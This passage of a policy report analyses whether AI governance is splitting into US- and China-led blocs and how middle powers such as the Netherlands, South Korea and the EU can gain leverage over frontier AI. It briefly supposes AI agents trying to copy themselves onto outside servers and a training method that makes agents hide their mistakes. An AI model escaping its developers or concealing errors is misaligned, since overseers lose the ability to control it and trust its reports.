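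This position suits China's interests. China is behind in chips and slightly behind in models, so it gains from open markets and from countries that refuse to take sides. If it took the lead, it might find exclusive groupings more attractive. Chinese officials may still be right about the harm rival blocs would do. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that separate supply chains would raise prices and slow development everywhere. It also claims that American export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers grow. They probably have, by removing a competitor, but the scale of chip smuggling suggests that Chinese developers strongly prefer American chips.

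| Test | American side | China's side | What would be a clear pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive membership | Proposed in a draft letter | No sign of it | A country has to leave one group to stay in the other |
| Shared rules inside | A framework for protecting technology | Mostly principles and training | Members control the same goods or require the same tests |
| Restrictions on outsiders | Strong for chips, under national laws | Rare earths, but few limits on models | Members withhold chips or models as a group |
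| Pressure on members | Threatened in the draft letter | None visible in AI | A member loses money or access for dealing with the rival |

The American side is therefore a loose coalition that some officials would like to turn into a bloc. China is recruiting countries to its side and benefits from keeping it open to them.

### Who signed which declaration

None of the first six governments to sign the Paris Call on AI safety, among them France and Canada, signed in San Francisco six days later. But a longer list of texts does not support the conclusion that America's partners have split into one group that wants safety rules and another that wants secure supply chains.

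The table lists some of the governments that show the pattern most clearly. The Paris column includes signatures up to 10 November, and the column for September's Call for Control of frontier models shows where governments stood at its launch.

| Government | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Call | Call for Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
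| Britain and Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Singapore and the UAE | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finland and Norway | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Guest at the launch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Britain and Japan joined the Paris Call a day late and then signed in San Francisco the same week. Finland and Norway, which wrote the Call for Control, were already members of Pax Silica, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). So was the Netherlands, whose absence from San Francisco is the most surprising because it was a founder and is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

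A missing signature may mean very little, because the State Department called the San Francisco meeting a founders' retreat and may not have invited most of the later members. Science and Technology Daily still reported ten signatories on 24 November, so the number does not seem to have grown.

These overlaps show that America's partners do not regard safety declarations and supply-chain declarations as rivals. They are right, because the texts cover different subjects and a government can consistently sign both. But the overlaps are almost no evidence about a division between the United States and China, since none of these texts is Chinese. For that, the relevant overlap is between Pax Silica and WAICO, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both in August. Most members of Pax Silica are American allies that would probably have stayed out of a Chinese-led body anyway, so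 the small overlap is not good evidence of American pressure.

Science and Technology Daily cites a September CSIS report that found many middle powers are "joining everything" instead of choosing sides. The State Department seems to have noticed this too, since it complains about it in its draft letter.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the supposed leaders of the two blocs, have begun to cooperate on AI. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, Trump and Xi had met in Washington, agreed to set up the system and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

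In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping AI under human control. The talks were to advance around the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

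The talks were still due on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the talks took place as planned or produced any agreement. The only confirmed result is therefore the September agreement to create a channel, which may not yet be able to handle a real incident.

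For the channel to work, the two governments would have to define what counts as a serious incident. If a Chinese model broke into an American bank, the victims would notice without an alert. The harder case is an incident inside a developer's own systems, such as agents trying to copy themselves onto outside servers. The other country would benefit most from early warning of these incidents, but the government that reported one would reveal how advanced its models are and how badly it controls them.

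A channel of this kind is limited evidence against blocs, because rivals that do not trust each other need a way to prevent misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when both led blocs and CoCom was in full operation. The promised exchange of testing methods would be better evidence, since members of a strict bloc would normally keep such knowledge among themselves.

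On paper, the United States has agreed to a more specific arrangement for AI alerts with China than with the G7, whose ministers created no new channel in October. This suggests that the American government is not trying to organise the world into AI blocs, since it would probably have started with its allies.

### The United Nations

The UN is the main alternative to blocs because it offers every country a place in the discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI research, neither of which can set binding rules. The Assembly planned the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

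The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. China and many American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. If the blocs were firm, the allies would have voted with the United States or at least abstained. But they lost nothing by voting in favour, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do if a vote put their supply of chips at risk.

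The Security Council has discussed AI several times since 2023. At a debate in September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The council could in principle bind every country, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it cannot impose rules on either without that country's consent. Both still take part in its meetings on AI, but that does not mean either would accept limits.

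In 2024, the United States and China co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly, which adopted both. The American one was on safe AI and the Chinese one on helping poorer countries to use AI. The later American opposition is therefore partly a choice by the present administration, and a future one could reverse it. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Washington should take part in these bodies because China will otherwise have more influence over the standards.

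### Whether blocs would make AI more dangerous

Some people worry that governments in rival blocs would share fewer warnings. Suppose a developer in Shanghai finds that a common training method makes agents hide their mistakes. An American developer that uses the same method would want to know at once. But if the two countries belong to hostile blocs, Chinese officials may see a weakness in American models that they can exploit, and may forbid the developer to publish the finding. The incident channel could help, but officials would still have to decide to use it.

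Blocs could also make each side hurry by leaving it less certain of the other's progress. Suppose a developer needs six months to test a new model properly, and its government knows the rival is four months behind. The developer can test for four months without losing the lead. If the blocs stop exchanging researchers and test results, the government may no longer be able to rule out that the rival is only one month behind, and it may allow just one month of testing. The danger has then grown, although neither side's technology has changed. However, a government that learned its rival was two weeks behind might hurry more than one that did not know.

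Rules that cover only one bloc also protect people for just a short time. Suppose the allies forbid the release of any model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws exceeds a certain level. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so unless China adopts a similar rule, a model with the forbidden ability will probably be free to download within a year, including in the allied countries. The allied rule would still be worth having, because defenders could use those months to repair software.

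Two objections weaken this case. First, the United States and China were racing before anyone founded Pax Silica or WAICO, so blocs would intensify an existing competition. Second, a bloc that enforced chip controls better could lengthen the American lead. Developers could use the extra time for testing if their governments required it. The San Francisco Declaration contains no such requirement, and a government that says it must win the race may prefer to use the time to build a stronger model.

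The argument about rules that stop at a border is the strongest of the three, because it depends least on how officials will behave. It also applies to any agreement that leaves China out, including a friendly one that pressures no one.

### Whether a small club is the quickest route to wider rules

Supporters of a small club reply that an agreement among nearly 200 countries would take many years and end in vague principles. Their argument holds only if a few like-minded governments can agree faster, those governments control enough of the technology for their rules to matter, and outsiders will accept those rules in order to join.

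Standards set by a small group of countries have spread widely before. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, including China, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. The task force publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. Governments therefore have a financial reason to comply, although the standards are not a treaty.

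Pax Silica has moved quickly, going from launch to a joint declaration with five planned working groups in under a year. Bean concedes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considers it the best placed grouping of its kind. Its members control most of the chip supply chain but not all the good models, so access to their models is a weaker attraction than access to the dollar banking system.

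The club also lacks an entry condition that would spread safety rules. A country can get off the task force's list by reducing its money-laundering risk, but there are no published criteria for what Canada or Mexico would have to do to join Pax Silica. Kazakhstan was admitted because of its minerals. As long as Washington chooses members for what they can supply, the group can grow without making AI models any safer.

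A small group of countries can agree on common rules without forming a bloc. Seven countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, after India tested a nuclear device using technology supplied for peaceful purposes. They agreed on conditions for exporting nuclear equipment. One of the seven was the Soviet Union, which joined because it also sold reactors and did not want its customers to build bombs. China became a member in 2004.

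An equivalent group for AI would consist of the countries that produce the most capable models, including China, and would start with dangers they all share. Its members might agree that developers should not release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and then agree on a test for that ability. The United States could join and keep its chip controls, just as it belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group alongside the Soviet Union while CoCom restricted trade with the Soviet Union. Most middle powers produce no frontier models, so they would have no seat in the group and would have to bargain for a say in its rules, as they already must with Washington.

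## What gives a middle power leverage

A country that makes no frontier models can bargain over the rules for them only if it has leverage, the ability to change another party's decision by changing what that party gains or loses. Its leverage depends largely on both sides' outside options, meaning what each can get if the negotiation fails. The side that would lose less from a failed negotiation usually gets the better deal.

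The economist Albert Hirschman applied this idea to trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s Nazi Germany had become the main customer of several small countries in southeastern Europe. Both sides gained from the trade, but Germany could replace any one of them far more easily than they could replace Germany, so only the small countries had to fear losing the trade.

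Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. A hospital that suddenly loses access to Claude is sensitive to the loss, but it is vulnerable only if it still has no good replacement after it has had time to look for one. Vulnerability matters more than sensitivity in a long negotiation.

*International Power*, a 2025 working paper by Ernest Liu and David Yang, tries to measure this kind of power. It compares how much each of two countries imports from the other, giving more weight to goods that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. Yang says in the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Because the measure counts imports, it leaves out American power over dollar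 payments and over foreign products that contain American technology, and these are large omissions in AI.

Hirschman later decided that his theory was too simple. In *Beyond asymmetry*, an essay from the 1970s, he argued that the weaker country often cares more about the relationship and works harder to change it, while the stronger one is focused on other matters. A small government with a few well-prepared officials can therefore do better than one would expect from the trade figures.

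### A bargaining example

In a hypothetical example, cooperation on frontier AI is worth a combined 100 to a leading country and an ally. Without a deal, the leader gets 60 and the ally gets 10, so a deal creates a surplus of 30. If they split the surplus equally, the ally ends up with 10 + 15 = 25.

| Situation | Leader without a deal | Ally without a deal | Surplus | Leader with a deal | Ally with a deal |
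|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| The ally finds an alternative | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| The leader loses an alternative | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| The ally makes a threat that hurts itself more | 50 | −5 | 55 | 77.5 | 22.5 |

The ally gains 5 whether it raises its own outside option by 10 or lowers the leader's by 10. In practice, the choice depends on which change takes fewer resources and is less likely to provoke retaliation.

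Having its own alternative is usually safer for an ally than threatening to withhold something the leader needs. If the talks collapse, the alternative leaves the ally with 20 instead of 10, while weakening the leader gains it nothing. The leader also has less reason to punish a country for buying a second supplier's model than for withholding something American companies need. But an alternative can be expensive, and if this one costs the ally more than 5, better terms alone won't cover the expense. A country that already controls a vital supply can threaten to withhold it at almost no initial cost.

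In the last row, the ally's threat backfires. If it withheld the supply, the leader would lose 10 and the ally 15, so the ally needs a deal even more than before and ends up with less. Assuming an equal split is also generous to the ally, since a leader that loses little by waiting may insist on more than half.

### Chip-making machines

The Netherlands appears to have more leverage than any other middle power because the Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in the world. These machines print the patterns on the most advanced chips, using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML also makes older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light and for which its only competitor is Japan's Nikon. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to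 halt ban* (2026).

Replacing ASML would probably take well over a decade. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan describes how an EUV machine makes light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, heating them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components, and only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors. ASML began investing in the technology in the 1990s, but chipmakers did not use it in volume until about 2019. Canon has worked for years on stamping patterns onto wafers instead, but the stamps wear out.

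Japan has a similar position in lesser-known chipmaking machines. Tokyo Electron, for example, makes almost all the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for EUV printing. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, has recommended an "ASML strategy" of occupying such chokepoints, which are stages in a supply chain that few actors control and that others cannot quickly replace.

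To test whether ASML gave the Dutch government any leverage, Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the two governments' talks from 2022 to 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling DUV immersion machines to China. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and imposed controls that June, but issued licences that let ASML keep shipping some of the machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

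Dutch resistance was less successful than it first appears, because the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after Washington complained about the shipments. American officials had restricted their own toolmakers first, partly to show that they would share the cost. But in October 2023 the United States also claimed control over some less advanced ASML machines containing any American parts, and the Netherlands adopted matching rules in September 2024.

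The most telling result is that no American official mentioned the risk of Dutch retaliation when Dylan asked why they had not used the foreign direct product rule sooner. The rule lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. It was a stronger tool, available from the beginning, and one official called it a "pistol on the table". The officials mostly cited the value of alliances, and some worried that foreign companies would stop using American parts.

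This evidence comes from former officials' memories of a single negotiation, and few people like to admit that they feared a small ally. Still, several regretted not pushing harder, which suggests that they didn't fear the Dutch. American goodwill protected the Netherlands more than ASML did, and that goodwill can disappear after an election.

Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives real leverage only if the leading power cannot easily replace it, losing it would hurt the leading power more than the country that controls it, and that country can survive retaliation long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two. ASML's light source comes from San Diego, and its machines depend on chips that American companies design. An embargo would also hit TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea before most American companies felt it.

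The Dutch government's limited control over ASML also weakens its leverage. It can refuse an export licence, but ASML has its own customers and shareholders, and the number of machines the company sold to China in 2023 surprised the government. guywj points out in *The Limits of Leverage* that ASML improves its machines by working closely with a handful of leading chipmakers, so cutting off even one of them could damage the technical lead that makes the company valuable. European governments also have little experience of directing private companies in this way.

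China's use of minerals is a useful comparison because China met all three conditions. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, recounts that soon after Beijing restricted exports of critical minerals, President Trump lowered tariffs and again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, and later the stronger H200. Nvidia had also lobbied for those sales, so the minerals may not explain everything. But China could do without the export revenue for months, and it does not rely on American troops or on an American parts supplier for its mines.

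### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress is again testing Dutch and Japanese leverage. The MATCH Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced in April 2026, would ban companies from selling or servicing certain older chip-making machines in China. Casteels (2026) explains in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to align their rules. If they did not, Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule to any machine with even one American component, which would include nearly everything ASML builds.

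The Dutch have responded by lobbying. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in June, as Sterling and Alper reported in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and sought support in Paris and other capitals. None of these Dutch politicians is known to have threatened to withhold a machine from an American company.

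As of 9 December, Congress could still vote on the bill within days. But Senator Ruben Gallego had said that it was too broad and might be left out of the annual defence bill, which would delay it to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A delay would be a small success for Dutch diplomacy, but it would not show that Congress feared an embargo. Gallego still expects enough support to keep restricting technology exports to China.

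China accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The research firm Morningstar estimated that €5 billion to €7 billion of sales were at risk, but thought ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere. The Dutch government is therefore defending its right to decide at least as much as the company's income.

Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* is more optimistic about the Dutch position, arguing that the controls on China show how little Washington controls the most important lever, because it needs Dutch cooperation to use it. That is partly right, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also doubts that the United States can simply align its allies' export rules. But if the bill passes, the Dutch would risk their access to American parts by refusing to cooperate. Export control is also a national power within the EU, so Washington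 can put pressure on The Hague alone.

### Advanced chips and memory

American AI companies depend on a steady supply of chips from Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and made almost all the leading AI chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The American company Micron made most of the rest.

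Replacement would take years in both cases. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It had its own engineers and the Taiwanese government's consent, and a rival would need longer. Micron could expand faster because it already makes the memory, but a new factory still takes several years, and customers must test each new product before relying on it.

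Yet Taiwan's threat to cut off Nvidia is the least believable. Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion, so carrying out the threat to get better access to AI models would endanger the country. The factory in Arizona also gives the United States a partial substitute for Taiwan's factories, and each further American factory improves that substitute. Taiwan might do better to negotiate for guaranteed access while American companies still depend on its factories.

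South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, but it is less exposed than Taiwan and so has a little more freedom. A full embargo on memory exports is still hard to imagine, partly because memory makers depend on American chip tools. But when AI developers want more memory than the factories can produce, a supplier can ask for favourable terms in return for a long contract, and the Korean government could encourage it to include access to models. Such a bargain would probably provoke far less anger than an export ban.

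### Energy, sites and capital

AI developers need electricity, land and money, and some middle powers have plenty of all three. Chatham House, the British think tank, considers cheap and reliable energy a new advantage for such countries. Norway generates nearly all its electricity from water and wind and has a state investment fund worth about $2 trillion. Canada has abundant hydropower. The United Arab Emirates has capital and can approve projects quickly. In May 2025 it announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

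Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier developers in return for guaranteed access to the models. The developers would also gain some independence from the US government. Forethought also recommends buying shares in the developers, but a few percent of the votes gives no control, and a US export order would bind a developer whatever its shareholders wanted.

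A country that hosts data centres has little leverage before construction, because the developer can choose among many countries. Its leverage grows once the buildings and power lines are in place. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in the 1970s, when governments renegotiated with oil and mining companies that could not take their wells and mines with them. The host gains less leverage over an AI company, which can ship its chips home or stop replacing them, leaving the data centre out of date after a few years. A state that seized a data centre would be unlikely to get more chips from the United States.

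Electricity exports gave Ontario little leverage over the United States in a 2025 tariff dispute. That March, the Canadian province put a 25% surcharge on electricity exports to three American states in response to tariffs. Trump threatened to double new tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium. Within about a day, Ontario suspended the surcharge and Trump dropped the doubling. The province gained little more than a meeting in Washington. The three states could have bought electricity elsewhere, but Canadian steelmakers had no comparable replacement for the American market.

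The Gulf states' capital has worked better as an offer than as a threat. The Emirates have put money into American AI and want American chips in return. Chatham House observes that such investments reinforce American dominance, and that a junior partner has few options if Washington's priorities change. A leader deciding whether to cut off a country would have to consider losing its future investment, but that loss is probably modest when American investors supply most of the capital.

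### Access to a large market

A country can have leverage as a buyer too. Sandbu (2026) stresses that the EU can deny access to its large consumer and financial markets, which no American company could quickly replace. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, by Brookings' count, so even rules that cover only government contracts can matter to a cloud company.

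Market size is essential to a middle power's leverage. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), puts Britain's share of global demand for cloud computing at about 3%. Amazon and Microsoft together take 70 to 80% of British cloud revenue, and fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. A British threat to buy elsewhere would have little effect, because the companies know few customers could carry it out.

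Governments also have more control over this decision than they do in ASML's case. The European Commission can fine a company or restrict a model under existing law. The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, goes further and allows limits on trade, services, investment and public contracts when a foreign government tries to force a change in policy. Using it requires a qualified majority, usually 15 of the 27 members with 65% of the population. Sandbu wants the EU to lower the threshold so that it can use the instrument against a threat before it is carried out.

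The EU kept enforcing its digital laws under American pressure, while Canada, a smaller market, gave way. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later. In August he threatened countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies with tariffs and limits on chip exports. The EU fined Google €2.95 billion less than two weeks later. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel tariffs to changes in European digital rules, and the next month the Commission fined X €120 million. The Commission's power to fine the makers of frontier models took effect on schedule in August 2026.

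The EU did not resist completely. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure was at most one cause. The comparison with Canada also covers only two cases, and Canada was unusually easy to pressure because it sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. Still, the comparison suggests that a government with a big market can protect its own laws.

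It is less clear that the EU could use its market to win access to American models. If it banned Claude because Washington might withdraw it, European users would lose the model anyway. In the bargaining example, threatening a ban lowers both sides' outside options, and probably the EU's more. Fines, cloud contracts and public purchasing are better tools because they cost the companies money while ministries keep the models they already use.

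### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much leverage a country needs depends on what it would lose without American models. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie build four scenarios by varying how fast frontier AI progresses and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap in usefulness between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. The table gives their description and advice for Chokepoint World. For the other three scenarios, the combinations and strategies are inferences from the scenarios' names and the two variables.

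| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Best strategy for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold a position in the supply chain that makes a cutoff costly for the United States |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate for a high tier and meet its security conditions |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services quickly around whatever models are available |
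| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use cheap models better than competitors do |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, a few companies have models that others cannot copy, and computing power brings large gains. Developers have learned to stop distillation, and American chip controls hold. Washington can then restrict the best models and has a strong reason to do so, since their cyber and military abilities far exceed those of Mythos. The paper acknowledges that the two variables are connected, because heavy spending on computing could produce both fast progress and a large premium. The world could also move between scenarios.

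*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues for adoption on the grounds that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies. Adoption works best when the premium is small. It can also increase leverage a little, since a developer would lose more revenue by cutting off a country that uses its models heavily. But the country would lose more too, and an American official who ordered a cutoff wouldn't bear the developer's losses.

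In December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed one on general tests, which points to a fairly small premium. But a lag in months is an imperfect measure, because faster progress can increase the premium even when the lag stays the same. If useful ability doubles every year, a model that is three months behind has about 84% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every four months, the same model has about 59%.

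Leicht's *Import Imperatives* adds that a small gap may matter a great deal where competition is intense, citing financial traders who spend heavily to gain microseconds. This is convincing for trading and hacking, where the faster or stronger side takes most of the reward, but less so for a tax office, which has no rival and can do most of its work with last year's model.

Carnegie's main claim is that leverage at supply-chain chokepoints helps middle powers in almost every future, and helps most where AI threatens them most. It does seem to help in almost every future, because a country needs chips to run even free models, so a position in the chip supply chain keeps some value. But when the premium is large, the United States has more to protect and more to withhold in retaliation, so chokepoint leverage is hardest to use when it is most valuable.

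Middle powers also have limited time to build leverage. Carnegie cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a large, risky investment that succeeded, but it took decades. Most middle powers cannot build another ASML before they find out which scenario they are in. They may have better chances in newer industries that no company yet dominates, such as automated laboratories that test what AI models design.

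### Whether allies that depend on American defence can use leverage

Many of the countries with the best chokepoints also rely on the United States for their security. If the Netherlands blocked a shipment to an American factory, Washington could respond with tariffs, stop sharing intelligence or question its own commitment to NATO. Guywj argues that the Dutch have less leverage than the United States once the dispute extends to military protection, finance and cloud services. Brookings expects that even a cooperative project among middle powers could lead Washington to tighten chip licences or use security relationships to discourage members, and it advises against using supply positions to apply pressure at all.

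One reply is that having no leverage is dangerous too. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* argues that as economies come to run on frontier AI, its owners will keep widening their lead over everyone else. If the dominant power then wanted a weaker country's land, a military base or a resource, that country could do little about it without economic leverage. An ally that gives up its leverage to avoid a quarrel today may therefore be weaker in a later one.

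The objection is decisive against an embargo by a country in immediate danger. Taiwan should not give up protection against invasion for better access to Claude. Chatham House accepts that aligning with a superpower can be the most rational choice for states facing acute security threats. The objection is weaker against smaller demands, such as notice before a non-emergency cutoff, because they would give Washington much less reason to retaliate.

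Sim and colleagues recommend keeping such leverage within allied coalitions as a deterrent, not using it routinely. But a deterrent has to be believable, and American officials were not even thinking about the Dutch one. A government could address this by setting out a limited response in advance. For example, a law could require it to review certain export licences whenever a supplier country cut off its hospitals or banks without evidence of danger. Even if the review stopped no shipments at first, American chipmakers would know that a cutoff could delay their machines and would have a reason to tell the White House before it ordered one.

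## Building leverage through a domestic AI sector

Most middle powers have nothing like ASML to bargain with, so many hope to gain leverage by building their own AI sectors. That could mean having a frontier developer, a developer some way behind the frontier, domestic data centres, companies that adapt other developers' models, or experts who can test models. The cheapest of these options costs less than $100 million a year, and the most expensive costs tens of billions.

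### How each part of a sector produces leverage

A frontier developer would give its country a full substitute for American models. It would also give the country a strong position in rule-making, since rules that left the country out would not cover every frontier developer. No middle power has such a company, and running one is expensive, with Anthropic's computing bill reaching nearly $10 billion in a single quarter.

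A domestic developer that is several months or a year behind the leading American companies offers a partial substitute for their models. If the country lost access to American models, users could keep working with the domestic one, though they would get worse answers, so they would have less to fear from a threatened cutoff. Training one such model can cost a few hundred million dollars, and keeping up for several years costs billions. The country also gains people who have trained a large model and can judge what American developers tell its government. But a national developer can change what that government wants from common rules. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly to protect companies such as Mistral.

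Domestic data centres give a country the computing power to run any model, including a free one. They can also give it leverage with the United States if American companies are short of capacity, though that leverage fades as the chips age. A large site costs billions of dollars, but foreign investors often pay much of it.

Companies that adapt and deploy other developers' models make it faster to switch suppliers. If a bank's software can send the same request to Claude, Gemini or a model on the bank's own servers, the bank can change supplier in days instead of months. Most of the cost is salaries, and the work pays for itself in ordinary times. These companies give the country a better outside option but no model of its own, so that option depends on somebody else continuing to offer one.

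Testing expertise is the cheapest of the five. It gives American developers useful warnings about flaws in their models and qualifies a country for mutual recognition, but it does not replace a model that has gone offline.

### Mistral, Cohere and Sakana

The French company Mistral is the strongest AI developer in Europe. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Samsung led the round, with the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as a co-lead.

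Mistral also owns computing power. In March it completed an $830 million loan to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). That is about $60,000 per GPU. The company trained its newest model, Large 4, on 3,800 GPUs in its own European data centres. At the same price, those GPUs would cost about $230 million.

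Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). This gives an American company a reason to oppose any order from Washington that would harm Mistral's data centres. But the critical chips are still American, as the article points out, so Mistral cannot expand without American consent.

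Cohere, a Toronto company, has focused on models small enough for a business to run inside its own systems. Its Command A, released in March 2025, needs only two GPUs. Cohere raised $500 million that August at a valuation of $6.8 billion, and the Canadian government had already promised it up to C$240 million for computing. A Canadian ministry could keep using such a model, mainly for office work, if foreign AI services were cut off.

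Tokyo's Sakana AI is known for combining and improving existing open models instead of training very large ones from scratch. This approach is an economical way to build expertise, but it works only while other developers keep publishing weights. Sakana raised ¥20 billion in November 2025, at a valuation of roughly $2.6 billion. The Japanese government also wants a large domestic model. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion on one over five years, with SoftBank and the AI company Preferred Networks taking part.

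### South Korea's change of plan

South Korea has tried the most direct approach, a state competition to build a national model. It began in June 2025 with five teams and a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). By August 2026 three teams remained: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. An official told the Korean site iNews24 that renting GPUs for one team for six months costs the government about 40 billion won, or $30 million (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*).

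The competition eliminated Motif Technologies, the entrant with the best benchmark score. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the judges found Motif's model less usable. These criteria are defensible for choosing office and factory software, but odd for a project that aims to reach 95% of the frontier. The minister in charge, Bae Kyung-hoon, conceded that a system designed a year and a half earlier might no longer suit a field that changes every few months.

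In October the government announced a second, much larger project. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in return for shares, possibly in a single new company, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest is for training data. The companies must match the state's money. The GPU budget is nearly $290,000 per GPU, almost five times the figure for Mistral's loan, so it presumably covers a good deal besides the chips. The project is due to begin in March 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

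The aim is now to compete with the leading Chinese open models. This is more realistic than matching Anthropic, but anyone can already download those models. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, was not persuaded by the explanation that the world had changed. "What was lacking was our strategy," he wrote, noting that American and Chinese AI had been advancing in 2025 too.

South Korea is also paying for a specialised cybersecurity model, and in September it chose a group led by Naver Cloud to build it, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). This is probably a better target, because access to American hacking tools has been the least reliable and a specialised model can be useful without being the best at everything.

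### Gulf data centres and Britain's testers

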